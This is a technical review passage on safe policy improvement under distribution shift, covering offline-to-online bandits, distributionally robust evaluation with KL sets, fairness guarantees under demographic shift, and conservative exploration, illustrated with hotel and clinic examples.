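Li and colleagues describe the benefit of dropping old data as about 100 extra steps a day in some specialties, but of these three specialties, only emergency medicine gained. The gain was 129 steps a day, or 168 with a discount factor of 0.95, which is about 2%. A randomly chosen cutoff gave almost no gain or a small loss, so where the cutoff fell seems to have mattered.

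In pediatrics, the policy learned without the old data led to 42 fewer steps a day than the policy learned from all the data, or 112 fewer with the higher discount factor. The p-values suggested that there had been two changes and that conditions after the second resembled those before the first. The method kept only the last few weeks of data, so it discarded older weeks that were still relevant. In family practice, the method detected no change and used all the data, so the two policies were the same.

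These figures are off-policy estimates, because no doctor received messages chosen by the learned policies. Li and colleagues give no standard errors for them, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Why finding no change doesn't prove stability

Running a stationarity test first, then relying on the ordinary safety test if no change is detected, can fail. The ten-week example shows how. Suppose the hotel compares the declining candidate's average in weeks 1 to 5 (0.64) with its average in weeks 6 to 10 (0.49). If the difference is significant at the 5% level, the hotel keeps the baseline. Otherwise, it runs the ordinary safety test on all ten weeks.

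| Visits per week | Chance of detecting the decline | Wrong deployment without this check | Wrong deployment with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 16% | 14% |
| 100 | 66% | 66% | 22% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

With 1,000 visits a week, the check works very well. With 100, it prevents most of the errors, but the remaining error rate of 22% is more than four times the permitted 5%. With 10, it hardly helps, because the log is too small to reveal the decline but large enough that a bad candidate sometimes passes.

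When a safety test has too little data, the hotel keeps the baseline, but when a stationarity test has too little data, the hotel assumes that nothing has changed and pools all its records. It would be more cautious to work out how large a change the log can rule out. With 100 visits a week, the comparison above has an 80% chance of detecting a steady decline only if the candidate loses at least 0.035 a week, or 0.32 between weeks 1 and 10.

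Recent changes matter most for deployment but are the hardest to detect. In the intern study, the search only covered changes between weeks 5 and 18 of the 22, so it could not have located one in the last four weeks.

Even with unlimited data, a test on the log couldn't distinguish the two hotels, because they diverge in week 11, after the log ends. Detecting that difference requires monitoring after deployment.

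### What a known limit on the change buys

Old data are much more useful if the hotel knows how much the candidate's performance could have changed since they were collected. Suppose the hotel wants a lower confidence bound on the candidate's current performance. It has data from 100 visits this week and 900 visits over the previous nine weeks, and it knows that the candidate's average performance over those nine weeks differs from its current performance by at most $V$.

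If the hotel uses only this week's visits, it must subtract $1.645\times0.1=0.164$ from its estimate. If it pools all 1,000 visits, it subtracts only 0.052 for random error, but also $0.9V$ for possible bias, because nine tenths of the data are old. With $V=0.05$, the total is 0.097, well below 0.164. With $V$ above 0.125, the total is larger than 0.164, so pooling is worse than using this week's visits alone. In the ten-week example, the older weeks average 0.58 and the current week 0.43, so $V$ would have to be at least 0.15, and the hotel should use only the current week.

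Recent work on offline-to-online learning formalizes this idea. An algorithm starts with old data and keeps learning by acting in the new environment. Researchers measure its success by regret, the total reward it loses compared with always acting optimally.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift*, study the case where an algorithm repeatedly chooses among a few actions. Their algorithm, Anchor-TS, gives each action a score that is the median of three numbers:

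- the average reward in the new data
- a random draw from the range of values that the new data make plausible
- a similar draw based on old and new data together, raised to allow for the known limit $V$.

If the old data are badly misleading, the third number will usually be the highest or lowest of the three, so the median will be one of the other two. If the old data are accurate, the third number is more precise than the second and the algorithm learns faster.

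The regret bound shows how much the old data are worth. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in current reward between the best action and an inferior one. Each old record of the inferior action counts as a fraction of a new one:

$$\max\left\{0,\ 1-\frac{3\omega}{\Delta}\right\},\qquad \omega=V+\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu_{\text{new}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ are the action's average rewards in the two environments. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and nothing has changed. With the correct limit, $V=0$, old records count in full. With $V=0.05$ they count for half, and with $V=0.1$ they count for nothing. Setting the limit too high can therefore waste good data. However, old records of the best action always count in full, because overestimating that action only makes the algorithm choose it more often.

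*Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) extends the approach to problems where actions affect later states. Its algorithm estimates the transition rules twice, once from new data and once from all data, and calculates a range of plausible rules for each estimate. It widens the second range to allow for the known limit on the shift, then keeps only the rules that lie in both ranges. The algorithm's regret bound is the smaller of the bounds for the two estimates, so at worst it matches the bound for learning from new data alone.

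Zhang and Sinclair show that old data covering all relevant situations well clearly help if there are more old episodes than new ones and the shift is smaller than roughly $1/\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of new episodes. Ignoring constant factors, that limit is 0.1 for 100 new episodes and 0.01 for 10,000. It tightens because enough new data are so precise on their own that even slightly biased old data add nothing. If the old data have poorer coverage, the permitted shift shrinks in proportion.

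#### Why some limit is necessary

Both papers require the user to supply the limit. Li, Chen and colleagues cite several proofs that, without prior knowledge of the shift, no algorithm can use old data to outperform learning from new data alone in every case. As with the two hotels, the log alone can't show whether the best action has changed. Relying on the log helps if nothing has changed and hurts if a different action is now best.

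A limit that is too low removes the protection. In simulations with misleading old data, Anchor-TS had the lowest regret of the methods tested, and raising the limit $V$ made it learn more slowly but never made it worse than ordinary learning from new data. But no simulation used a $V$ below the true shift, so these results don't show how much harm a limit that is too low would cause.

Low regret is also a weaker guarantee than safe policy improvement. It limits the total loss over the whole learning period, but the algorithm may still try actions that are worse than the baseline. A retailer might accept that while it learns which offers work, but a clinic adjusting insulin doses would need each new policy to pass a safety test first. For that test, the clinic could subtract the largest possible bias from the lower confidence bound, as in the hotel calculation.

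## Can a guarantee cover every change up to a stated size?

The limit $V$ in the hotel's calculation applied directly to the candidate's performance, and somebody had to supply it. Distributionally robust methods limit how the environment can change instead. The user chooses a set of possible future environments, and the method scores each policy by its lowest performance in that set. If the future environment is in the set, the policy will do at least as well as its score, apart from random error in estimating it.

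### Scoring a policy by its worst case

Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, define the set with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $P$ is the distribution behind the log and $Q$ a possible future distribution, the divergence is

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

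The divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is zero if the two are identical, and it grows as outcomes that were rare in the log become common. The set contains every $Q$ whose divergence from $P$ is at most a chosen radius $\kappa$.

Suppose a clinic's candidate policy brings 70% of patients into the target glucose range, and each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0. If the success rate fell to 0.55, the divergence would be

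$$0.55\log\frac{0.55}{0.70}+0.45\log\frac{0.45}{0.30}=-0.133+0.182\approx0.05$$

With a radius of 0.05, the candidate's score is therefore 0.55. With a radius of 0.2, it is 0.39.

Rewards with many possible values seem to require a search through infinitely many environments. Blanchet and colleagues avoid this with a dual form, an equivalent problem with only one unknown number, $\alpha$:

$$\min_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le\kappa}\mathbb E_Q[r]=\max_{\alpha\ge0}\left\{-\alpha\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-r/\alpha}\big]-\alpha\kappa\right\}$$

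The expectation on the right is over the logged environment, so one can estimate it from the log with importance weights. For the clinic at a radius of 0.05, the best $\alpha$ is about 1.55, and the two terms are 0.627 and 0.077, whose difference is again 0.55. The solution also identifies the worst environment, which multiplies the logged probability of each reward $r$ by a factor proportional to $e^{-r/\alpha}$, so low rewards become more common. Here, failures become 1.5 times as common as in the log and successes 0.79 times as common.

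The estimate's random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ and is approximately normal in a large log. A safety test could therefore subtract 1.645 standard errors from the estimated score, as it would from an ordinary average. The resulting score would allow for both random error and any change within the radius.

#### What the set leaves out

A guarantee over a KL set covers only environments made of situations and outcomes that were possible in the logged one, however large the radius. If tour groups never visited the hotel, the set excludes every environment with tour groups. Sets based on other distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, can include new situations because these distances depend on how far outcomes move.

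Using KL divergence also amounts to assuming that noisy rewards are the most likely to fall. An action that always earned 0.7 in the log keeps a score of 0.7 at every radius, because KL divergence allows only rewards that were possible when the data was logged. In a simulation by Blanchet and colleagues, the robust policy shifted away from the action with the noisiest rewards and toward the one with the steadiest. That shift makes sense only if steady rewards are also less likely to change, and they may not be. For example, a hotel's partner might pay a fixed commission for years and then cut it.

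The same radius also allows a much larger proportional drop in some rewards than in others. With a radius of 0.1, the clinic's success rate can fall from 0.70 to 0.49, but a click rate of 0.10 can fall to less than 0.001. At 0.105, the set includes an environment in which nobody clicks. A hotel with a low click rate therefore can't take a radius from a clinic's study and expect the same degree of caution.

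### Should the set include changes in the mix of visitors?

The method of Blanchet and colleagues allows contexts and rewards to change together. Wang and colleagues argue that guarding against both is more cautious than necessary, because a company can usually measure a context shift and correct for it. Their method keeps the mix of contexts fixed and lets only the rewards in each context change.

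Suppose half of the clinic's patients have mild diabetes and half severe, and the candidate succeeds with 95% of the mild cases and 45% of the severe ones. Its average success rate is 0.70, as before.

| Radius | Worst case if mix and success rates can change | Worst case if only success rates can change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

At a radius of 0.2, the worst case in the middle column raises the share of severe cases from 50% to 68%. If the clinic has counted its patients and knows the share is still 50%, it gains nothing by preparing for that increase.

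The smaller set always lies inside the larger one because of the chain rule for KL divergence, which makes the total divergence equal to the divergence between the two mixes of contexts plus the average divergence between the reward distributions within each context. The first part is zero when the mix is fixed. Wang and colleagues also apply the limit to each context separately, so the worst case can't concentrate all the change in a few contexts.

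*Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) narrows the set differently, by placing the uncertainty on individual conditional probabilities in a causal model. It describes overly conservative policies as the main drawback of the usual sets. The paper uses prescribing cholesterol drugs as an example.

#### How the concept-drift method works

The robust value of a policy that picks one action in each situation is the average, over today's contexts, of the worst expected reward in each context:

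$$V_\kappa(\pi)=\mathbb E_{s\sim P}\left[\min_{Q_s:\,D(Q_s\|P_s)\le\kappa}\mathbb E_{Q_s}\big[r(\pi(s))\big]\right]$$

Here $P_s$ is the logged distribution of rewards in situation $s$, and $Q_s$ is a possible future one. Every context now has its own worst case, so the dual form needs two numbers for each. The first, $\alpha(s)$, controls how strongly the worst case favors low rewards. The second, $\eta(s)$, makes the new probabilities add up to one. Wang and colleagues combine them in a function of the situation and the reward:

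$$G(s,r)=\alpha(s)\exp\left(-\frac{r+\eta(s)}{\alpha(s)}-1\right)+\eta(s)+\alpha(s)\,\kappa$$

With the best choice of $\alpha$ and $\eta$, the robust value is the average of $-G$ under the policy.

To estimate it, the method divides the log into at least three parts and rotates their roles. One part supplies estimates of $\alpha$, $\eta$ and the behavior policy $\pi_b$. A second supplies a model $\hat g(s)$ that predicts $G$ from the situation. The remaining records give

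$$\hat V_\kappa(\pi)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left\{\frac{\mathbb 1[\pi(s_i)=a_i]}{\hat\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}\big(\hat G(s_i,r_i)-\hat g(s_i)\big)+\hat g(s_i)\right\}$$

The structure resembles the earlier estimator that corrected old predictions with current data, with $G$ in place of the reward.

The estimator is called doubly robust because the errors in $\hat\pi_b$ and $\hat g$ matter mainly through their product. If both shrink slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the final estimate still has an error of order $n^{-1/2}$. This helps when the hotel has to estimate how often its old policy showed each offer. The estimates of $\alpha$ and $\eta$ don't have this protection and must each converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

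The method chooses the policy with the highest estimated robust value. It fits $\alpha$ and $\eta$ once per action, since fitting them for every possible policy would be infeasible. The chosen policy's robust value falls short of the best available by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general, but the constants in their upper bound are too large for it to certify anything in practice. One of its terms is $65/\sqrt n$ multiplied by a further constant. For a log of 19,500 records, $65/\sqrt n$ alone is 0.47, while the policies in their simulation had robust values of 0.23 or less.

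#### What the experiments found

The simulation had three actions, and rewards were noisier for some than for others. Wang and colleagues compared their method with the joint-shift method, which they adapted to work with estimated action probabilities. The table gives the robust value of each method's policy after training on 19,500 records, averaged over 50 repetitions.

| Radius | Method for reward changes only | Method for joint changes |
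|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.231 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.168 | 0.062 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.022 |

The differences are large, but the new method was designed to maximize this score. Wang and colleagues also tested the policies on 100 test sets whose reward distributions they changed at random, by a divergence of 0.1, rather than assuming the worst case. They recorded each policy's lowest average, which was 0.217 for the new method and 0.202 for the joint method. The new method's lead was still statistically clear but had shrunk from 0.106 to 0.015.

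Real drift probably falls between the two tests. The second test changed each record's reward distribution separately, so increases and decreases would largely cancel in the average. A new competitor would lower most of the hotel's click rates together, but it is unlikely to do so in exactly the most damaging pattern.

Wang and colleagues found the same advantage on data from a French experiment that assigned unemployed people to public or private counseling. Neither method compares its policy with a baseline, so a high robust value doesn't by itself show that replacing the old policy is safe.

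### Comparing both policies in the same environment

An obvious way to add a baseline is to require that the candidate's worst case be at least as good as the baseline's best case. This can reject a candidate that is better in every environment in the set. Suppose there are only two:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The candidate fails the test because its worst value, 0.4, is 0.1 below the baseline's best value, 0.5. But those values come from different environments, only one of which will occur, and the candidate is better by 0.1 in either one. The baseline would also fail this test against itself, since its worst value is 0.3 and its best is 0.5.

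Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, therefore compare the policies inside each environment before looking for the worst case:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ \big(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_{\text{base}},\xi)\big)$$

Here $\Xi$ is the set of possible environments. The baseline scores zero because it is compared with itself in every environment, so the best score can't be negative. In an example from the paper, the optimal policy earns at least −9 and the baseline at most +10, so the separate test rejects the optimal policy, even though it beats the baseline by at least 1 whenever both run in the same environment.

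#### How much caution the pairing saves

The benefit is greatest when the two policies agree on most decisions. Suppose the clinic's candidate changes the dose for only 20% of patients, and their success rate is 90% with the new dose and 40% with the old one. The other 80% get the same treatment under both policies, and it succeeds 65% of the time. The overall success rate is 70% for the candidate and 60% for the baseline. The table shows the largest KL radius at which the candidate still passes each comparison, assuming that only outcomes can change and that the log is large enough for random error to be negligible.

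| Comparison | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| Candidate's worst case against baseline's best case | 0.006 |
| Candidate's worst case against a fixed 0.60 | 0.024 |
| Both policies in the same environment | 0.34 |

The last figure assumes that a patient's outcome with one dose is independent of what it would have been with the other. The candidate would lose its advantage only if the new dose's success rate in the affected group fell to 71% and the old dose's rose to 71%. Outcomes for the other 80% of patients don't affect this comparison, because both policies treat them alike. Under either of the other comparisons, even a slight change in those outcomes can leave the clinic with only the baseline.

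#### From two environments to a set of models

Petrik and colleagues work with decision processes that have many states. They fit transition probabilities to the log and allow the true ones to differ by a limit $e(s,a)$, summed over all next states. With $N$ observations of a state and action, they set

$$e(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\log\frac{|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

For the earlier grid of 25 squares and four moves, with $\delta=0.05$, a thousand observations give a limit of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 2. This limit covers only sampling error in a fixed environment. To also cover a changing environment, one would add the largest amount the probabilities could have changed since logging.

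The best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose one action gains 1 over the baseline in the first environment and nothing in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss guarantees an expected gain of 0.5 in both environments.

Finding the best policy exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is known. The problem is hard because a single environment has to be both bad for the candidate and good for the baseline. Petrik and colleagues simplify the problem by treating the transitions that follow the baseline's actions as exactly known. They argue that the baseline usually produced the log, so data on its actions are plentiful, and that errors in these transitions tend to affect both policies similarly.

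The first argument fails if the environment changes, because even plentiful old data can't show what has happened since. Suppose the hotel's candidate policy sends more visitors than the baseline to a booking page that both policies handle identically. If fewer of that page's visitors now book, the candidate loses more than the baseline. The shortcut assumes this won't happen, so a user who expects drift can't rely on its guarantee.

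In the 2016 experiments, the shortcut did well with limited data from a fixed environment. On a simulated customer website, it improved on the baseline even when the model was very uncertain, while fully trusting the fitted model could produce a much worse policy. The shortcut also did best in most cases at deciding when to buy and sell electricity using a battery, where the battery's physics were known and only price movements were uncertain.

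### When only the population mix changes

Sometimes it is more realistic to assume the reverse, that the shares of different groups change while each group stays the same. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues developed Shifty for this case in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (2022). Shifty is a Seldonian algorithm, Thomas and colleagues' term for a method that returns a solution only if it passes a high-confidence test of the user's safety requirements.

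Shifty trains classifiers subject to a limit on unfairness, such as the difference between men and women in the rate of favorable predictions. The user states either the future share of each group or a range for each share. If the shares are known, Shifty reweights the held-out data to match them. If only ranges are known, it searches for the mix within those ranges that gives the worst confidence bound and accepts the classifier only if that bound is within the limit.

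Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census data and on records of university entrance exams and students' later success. Its classifiers stayed within the fairness limits after the mix changed, while those from existing methods often did not.

The same idea suits safe policy improvement. If the clinic expects between 40% and 60% of its patients to have severe diabetes, a candidate policy that succeeds with 95% of mild cases and 45% of severe ones will have an average success rate of at least $0.4\times0.95+0.6\times0.45=0.65$. A KL set for joint changes needs a radius of 0.02 to include the mix with 60% severe cases, and the policy's worst-case average over that set is 0.61. The range gives a higher guarantee and is easier to discuss with a doctor.

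However, the guarantee depends on the makeup of each group staying the same. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues write in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) that most real shifts combine several kinds of change. If a clinic takes over patients from a closed hospital, its share of severe cases may rise, and the new patients with severe cases may also be older than the previous ones. Splitting patients into finer groups helps, but leaves fewer records in each group.

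Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, let each group change internally, up to its own limit. In one version, the bound on unfairness after the change is today's unfairness plus, for each group, the permitted shift multiplied by the fastest rate at which unfairness can grow as that group shifts. If unfairness is 0.05 today and each of two groups has a rate of 0.5 and a permitted shift of 0.1, the bound is $0.05+0.05+0.05=0.15$.

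Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with real changes in US census data between 2014 and 2018. They concluded that the bounds are usable even when the simplifying assumptions behind them hold only approximately. Someone deploying a classifier in 2014 would still have had to guess the size of the change, because the 2018 data needed to measure it did not exist yet.

### Who sets the radius?

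All these guarantees apply only if the real change falls inside the set. Wang and colleagues describe choosing the radius as a limitation of their method and of distributionally robust methods in general. A radius that is too small gives almost no protection, and one that is too large makes the policy overly cautious.

#### Learning from past changes

Blanchet and colleagues suggest estimating the radius from differences between known environments. Their example is an experiment with 180,002 voters in 101 Michigan cities, who each received either no letter or one of four letters encouraging them to vote. To plan for a new city, one can measure how much the existing cities differ and use that as the radius.

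The largest past change can serve as the stated size if the next change resembles the earlier ones and there are enough of them. If the next change comes from the same distribution as $n$ independent past changes, the chance that it is larger than all of them is $1/(n+1)$. Being 95% sure that it isn't requires 19 past changes. A hotel with four years of records has three year-to-year changes, so the chance of exceeding the largest is 25%. The safety test's own error probability can add to this chance.

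*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes a way to adjust the radius to current conditions. The method forecasts the next outcome and trains the radius to match a high quantile of the forecast errors in similar circumstances. The training objective penalizes a radius that is larger than necessary or that too many errors exceed. This could give a hotel a small radius in quiet months and a larger one in volatile months. But the method relies on past errors to predict future ones, so an unprecedented shock can still fall outside the set.

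#### Choosing what one can afford

Blanchet and colleagues also suggest treating the radius as insurance. A company calculates the best worst-case value for a range of radii and picks the largest radius at which it can accept the drop in that value. If the best worst-case value is 0.70 at a radius of zero and 0.55 at 0.05, a clinic willing to give up 0.15 would choose 0.05.

They reply to the charge that the policy is too cautious by saying that the clinic will usually give up less than this amount. If the environment doesn't change, the robust policy achieves its ordinary value, which is higher than its worst-case value. If the change is larger than expected, they argue, a policy with no protection would have done much worse. The first point follows from the definition of a worst case. The second is plausible but not certain, because a change outside the set might hurt the robust policy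 more.

A budget also doesn't measure how much the environment is likely to change, which is a serious weakness for a safety guarantee. Two clinics with the same patients but different finances would choose different radii, and at most one could match the real risk.

#### How much the choice matters

Blanchet and colleagues describe their results as insensitive to the radius used in training. They trained a policy with a radius of 0.2 and scored it at radii from 0.02 to 0.40. At every radius, it did slightly better than an ordinary policy trained without allowing for changes. It scored 0.216 against 0.214 at the smallest radius and 0.065 against 0.060 at the largest.

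In those figures, raising the radius from 0.02 to 0.40 cut the same policy's guaranteed value by 70%, while switching from the ordinary policy to the robust one added less than 0.005. The radius therefore had little effect on which policy looked better, but it could easily determine whether either one passed a safety test against a fixed baseline value.

The radius used in training matters in other settings too. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a simulated hopping robot under three levels of noise. A small radius was enough at the lowest level. At the highest level, the robot performed poorly with the smallest radius, and a radius 20 or 50 times as large restored its performance. The experimenters knew how much noise they had added, but someone deploying a real robot would have to choose the radius before knowing the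 noise level.

An analyst can avoid choosing a single radius by calculating how much change would reverse the decision. In the earlier example of leisure and business travelers, the hotel's candidate earns 0.075 more per visit than the old policy from leisure travelers and 0.075 less from business travelers, so it is better as long as leisure travelers make up more than half of visits. They made up 80% of the log, and a fall to 50% corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.22. A manager would struggle to judge whether 0.22 is large, but may have a good idea whether business travelers could become the majority next season.

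## When is a baseline that was safe in the past still a valid reference?

The hotel's candidate policy beats the old policy as long as leisure travelers make up more than half of visits, but this comparison doesn't show whether either policy is good enough. If a change in the environment has made the old policy much worse, a candidate can beat it and still do harm. A change can also make the old policy better, in which case a candidate that beats its past results may still do worse than the old policy would now.

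### Three references that separate when the environment changes

A safety test can compare a candidate policy with the baseline's past score, with the score the baseline would get if it kept running, or with a floor, which is an absolute standard of acceptable harm. In a stationary environment, the baseline's past and future scores are equal, so a candidate that beats one also beats the other. If the baseline is above the floor, that candidate is too.

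Suppose a clinic scores its dosing policies by the share of patients in the target glucose range. The baseline policy scored 0.50 in the logged data, and the doctors consider anything below 0.45 unacceptable. The environment then changes in one of two ways.

| | Baseline falls | Baseline rises |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's past score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Floor | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Baseline's future score | 0.35 | 0.60 |
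| Candidate's future score | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Does the candidate beat the past score? | No | Yes |
| Does it beat the baseline's future score? | Yes | No |
| Does it meet the floor? | No | Yes |

The baseline's score might fall because a wave of infections has made patients less responsive to insulin. Out of every 1,000 patients, the candidate keeps 50 more in range than the baseline would, but 50 fewer than the doctors accept. The candidate passes a test against the baseline's future score and is deployed. It fails a test against the past score or the doctors' floor, which returns "No Solution Found" and leaves the baseline running at 0.35. Keeping the baseline is therefore unsafe here, although the usual procedures treat it as the safe choice. The clinic needs an option outside both policies, such as having doctors set each dose by hand. If it has none, the candidate is the lesser harm.

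The baseline might rise because new glucose sensors make the old dosing formula work better. If the clinic still tests the candidate against the old log's value of 0.50, it would deploy the candidate and leave 50 in every 1,000 patients worse off than if it had kept the old formula.

SPIN's upper bound on the baseline's forecast and the paired worst-case comparison address the baseline's future score, but neither sets a floor for the candidate's score. A clinic can require a candidate to pass both a baseline comparison and a floor test, and can run each at the full 5% error probability, because an unacceptable candidate violates at least one requirement and a valid test of that requirement wrongly passes it at most 5% of the time. A floor also limits the harm if the clinic replaces its policy repeatedly and accepts a small loss each time.

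#### When old comparisons outlast old scores

Sometimes a log remains a good guide to the difference between two policies after both of their scores have gone out of date. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) includes a model of this kind, in which the reward for action $a$ at time $t$ is

$$r_{t,a}=b_t+\theta_a+\epsilon_{t,a}$$

Here $b_t$ is a level that all actions share at time $t$, $\theta_a$ is the action's own fixed contribution, and $\epsilon_{t,a}$ is noise. If the new sensors raised every policy's score by 0.10, the candidate would have scored 0.45 in the old log, against 0.50 for the baseline. The clinic would correctly reject the candidate if it compared the two within that log. It would wrongly accept the candidate only if it compared the candidate's 0.55 from a recent pilot with the baseline's 0.50 from the old log.

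Many changes don't affect all policies equally. When the spa weekend became less appealing, this hurt the hotel's candidate policy more than its old one, because the candidate showed that offer more often. In such cases, the difference between the policies' old scores is as outdated as the scores themselves.

The floor can also go out of date. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that fixed constraints can become unsafe or too cautious as conditions change, and proposes generating them from a forecast of those conditions. This makes sense for operating rules whose effect depends on the patient, such as a maximum insulin dose. It is riskier for the standard of harm itself, because a clinic that lowered its floor to 0.35 whenever it forecast a bad season would approve the outcomes the floor was meant to prevent.

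### Exploration on a budget earned by the baseline

The choice of reference matters even more for algorithms that learn while they run. They have to try new actions to find good ones, and some will be bad. Conservative exploration limits the total reward lost to these trials relative to a baseline. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem with a fictional company that cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point.

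The method keeps a running budget. If $\mu_0$ is the baseline's expected reward per visit, $\mu_{a_s}$ is the expected reward of the action taken on visit $s$, and $\alpha$ is the share of revenue the company can afford to lose, the budget after $t$ visits is

$$Z_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{a_s}-(1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0$$

The company stays within its limit as long as the budget is never negative. Each visit that uses the baseline adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget, which is 0.05 when $\mu_0=0.50$ and $\alpha=0.1$. A visit that uses an action earning 0.30 reduces the budget by $0.45-0.30=0.15$, so three baseline visits offset one such trial. An action that the algorithm has never tried might earn nothing, so the algorithm has to reserve 0.45 for it, which takes nine baseline visits to accumulate.

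On each visit, the algorithm picks the action that could plausibly be the best. It then calculates a lower bound on the budget that would remain after that action. If the bound is at least zero, it takes the action. Otherwise, it plays the baseline.

All of this requires a value for $\mu_0$. Wu and colleagues first assume that the algorithm knows it, which they consider reasonable when a company has used its default for a long time. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) make the same assumption in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, on the grounds that a company usually has a large amount of data about its own strategy. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) justify it by the historical data in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. All three papers also offer a version for an unknown baseline, which replaces the known value with an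 upper confidence bound. In the simulations of Wu and colleagues, estimating the baseline made little difference.

#### What drift does to the budget

Suppose an algorithm that uses the recorded value $\mu_0=0.50$ has played the baseline 1,000 times and built up a budget of 50 when the environment changes. If the baseline's reward falls to 0.35, the algorithm still counts each play of the baseline as earning 0.50. If the reward rises to 0.60, the algorithm may settle on another action that earns 0.52, because that is more than the recorded 0.50.

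| | Baseline falls to 0.35 | Baseline rises to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm runs | Baseline | Another action, earning 0.52 |
| Minimum the company needs per visit | 0.45, from its original revenue | 0.54, which is 90% of the baseline's new reward |
| Recorded change in budget per visit | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Actual change per visit | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Visits until the actual budget is gone | 500 | 2,500 |
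| Recorded budget at that point | 75 | 225 |

In both cases the recorded budget grows while the actual one runs out. The two columns use different minimums because the right one depends on the company's purpose. A company that must pay fixed bills needs 90% of its old revenue, while one that wants to know what the experiment is costing it should compare with what the baseline would earn now. By the second minimum, a company loses nothing by playing the baseline, even if the baseline now earns less than it used to.

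The algorithm may still miss an improvement. It compares other actions with the recorded 0.50, so once it learns that an action earns 0.40, it rejects that action and keeps playing a baseline that earns 0.35.

Estimating $\mu_0$ corrects for a change in the baseline only slowly, because the estimate gives old and new visits equal weight. After 1,000 visits at 0.50 and 500 at 0.35, the average is 0.45, and the upper bound is higher. If the baseline improves after the algorithm has stopped playing it, the estimate doesn't change.

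Kazerouni and colleagues allow somewhat more change. Their baseline's reward can differ on every visit because the visitors differ, but the rule that links features to rewards must stay fixed, so the method allows for context shift but not concept drift. Wu and colleagues also study a setting in which the rewards of the other actions can change arbitrarily, but the baseline's reward is constant there too. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) still gives the baseline a known constant reward, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) still assumes that the learner knows the baseline's reward and that the reward rule is fixed.

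#### Why playing the baseline may not restore the budget

When actions affect later states, returning to the baseline may not restore its usual performance, even if the environment is unchanged. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that exploration can lead to a state that the baseline would never have reached, and from which it performs badly. If an experimental dose has destabilized a patient, the usual dose may not bring the usual results for some time. A clinic whose baseline underperforms after an experiment therefore has to work out whether the environment has changed or the experiment has left its patients in a worse state.

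Another weakness of a cumulative budget is that a surplus from good months can offset harm in bad ones. With a surplus of 50 and a minimum of 0.45, an algorithm could treat 500 patients with a policy that scores 0.35. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by requiring every episode's expected reward to stay above a fixed floor. Its algorithm mixes an exploratory policy with the baseline and gives the exploratory policy only as much weight as the floor allows.

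The algorithm doesn't need to know the baseline's exact score, but the baseline must be above the floor. One term in the bound on the algorithm's loss during learning grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. If the floor is 0.45 and the baseline drops from 0.50 to 0.46, the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 and that term becomes 25 times as large, other things being equal. If the baseline drops below 0.45, the algorithm has no safe policy to fall back on. Similarly, *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) starts its agent with a policy known to be strictly within the safety limit, so that the agent can avoid all violations while learning.

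### Methods that allow the baseline to drift

An algorithm can avoid relying on the baseline's old score by comparing itself with the baseline on the same rounds. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) does this for problems where each decision combines several items, such as the offers on a hotel's web page, and the loss from each item can change arbitrarily from one round to the next.

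The DUET algorithm divides its decisions between the baseline and a learning algorithm. It uses importance weighting to estimate how far each falls short of the best fixed choice in the current phase. If the baseline falls far short while the learner stays within an allowance, DUET doubles the learner's share. If the learner exceeds the allowance, DUET doubles the allowance and restarts with a smaller share for the learner.

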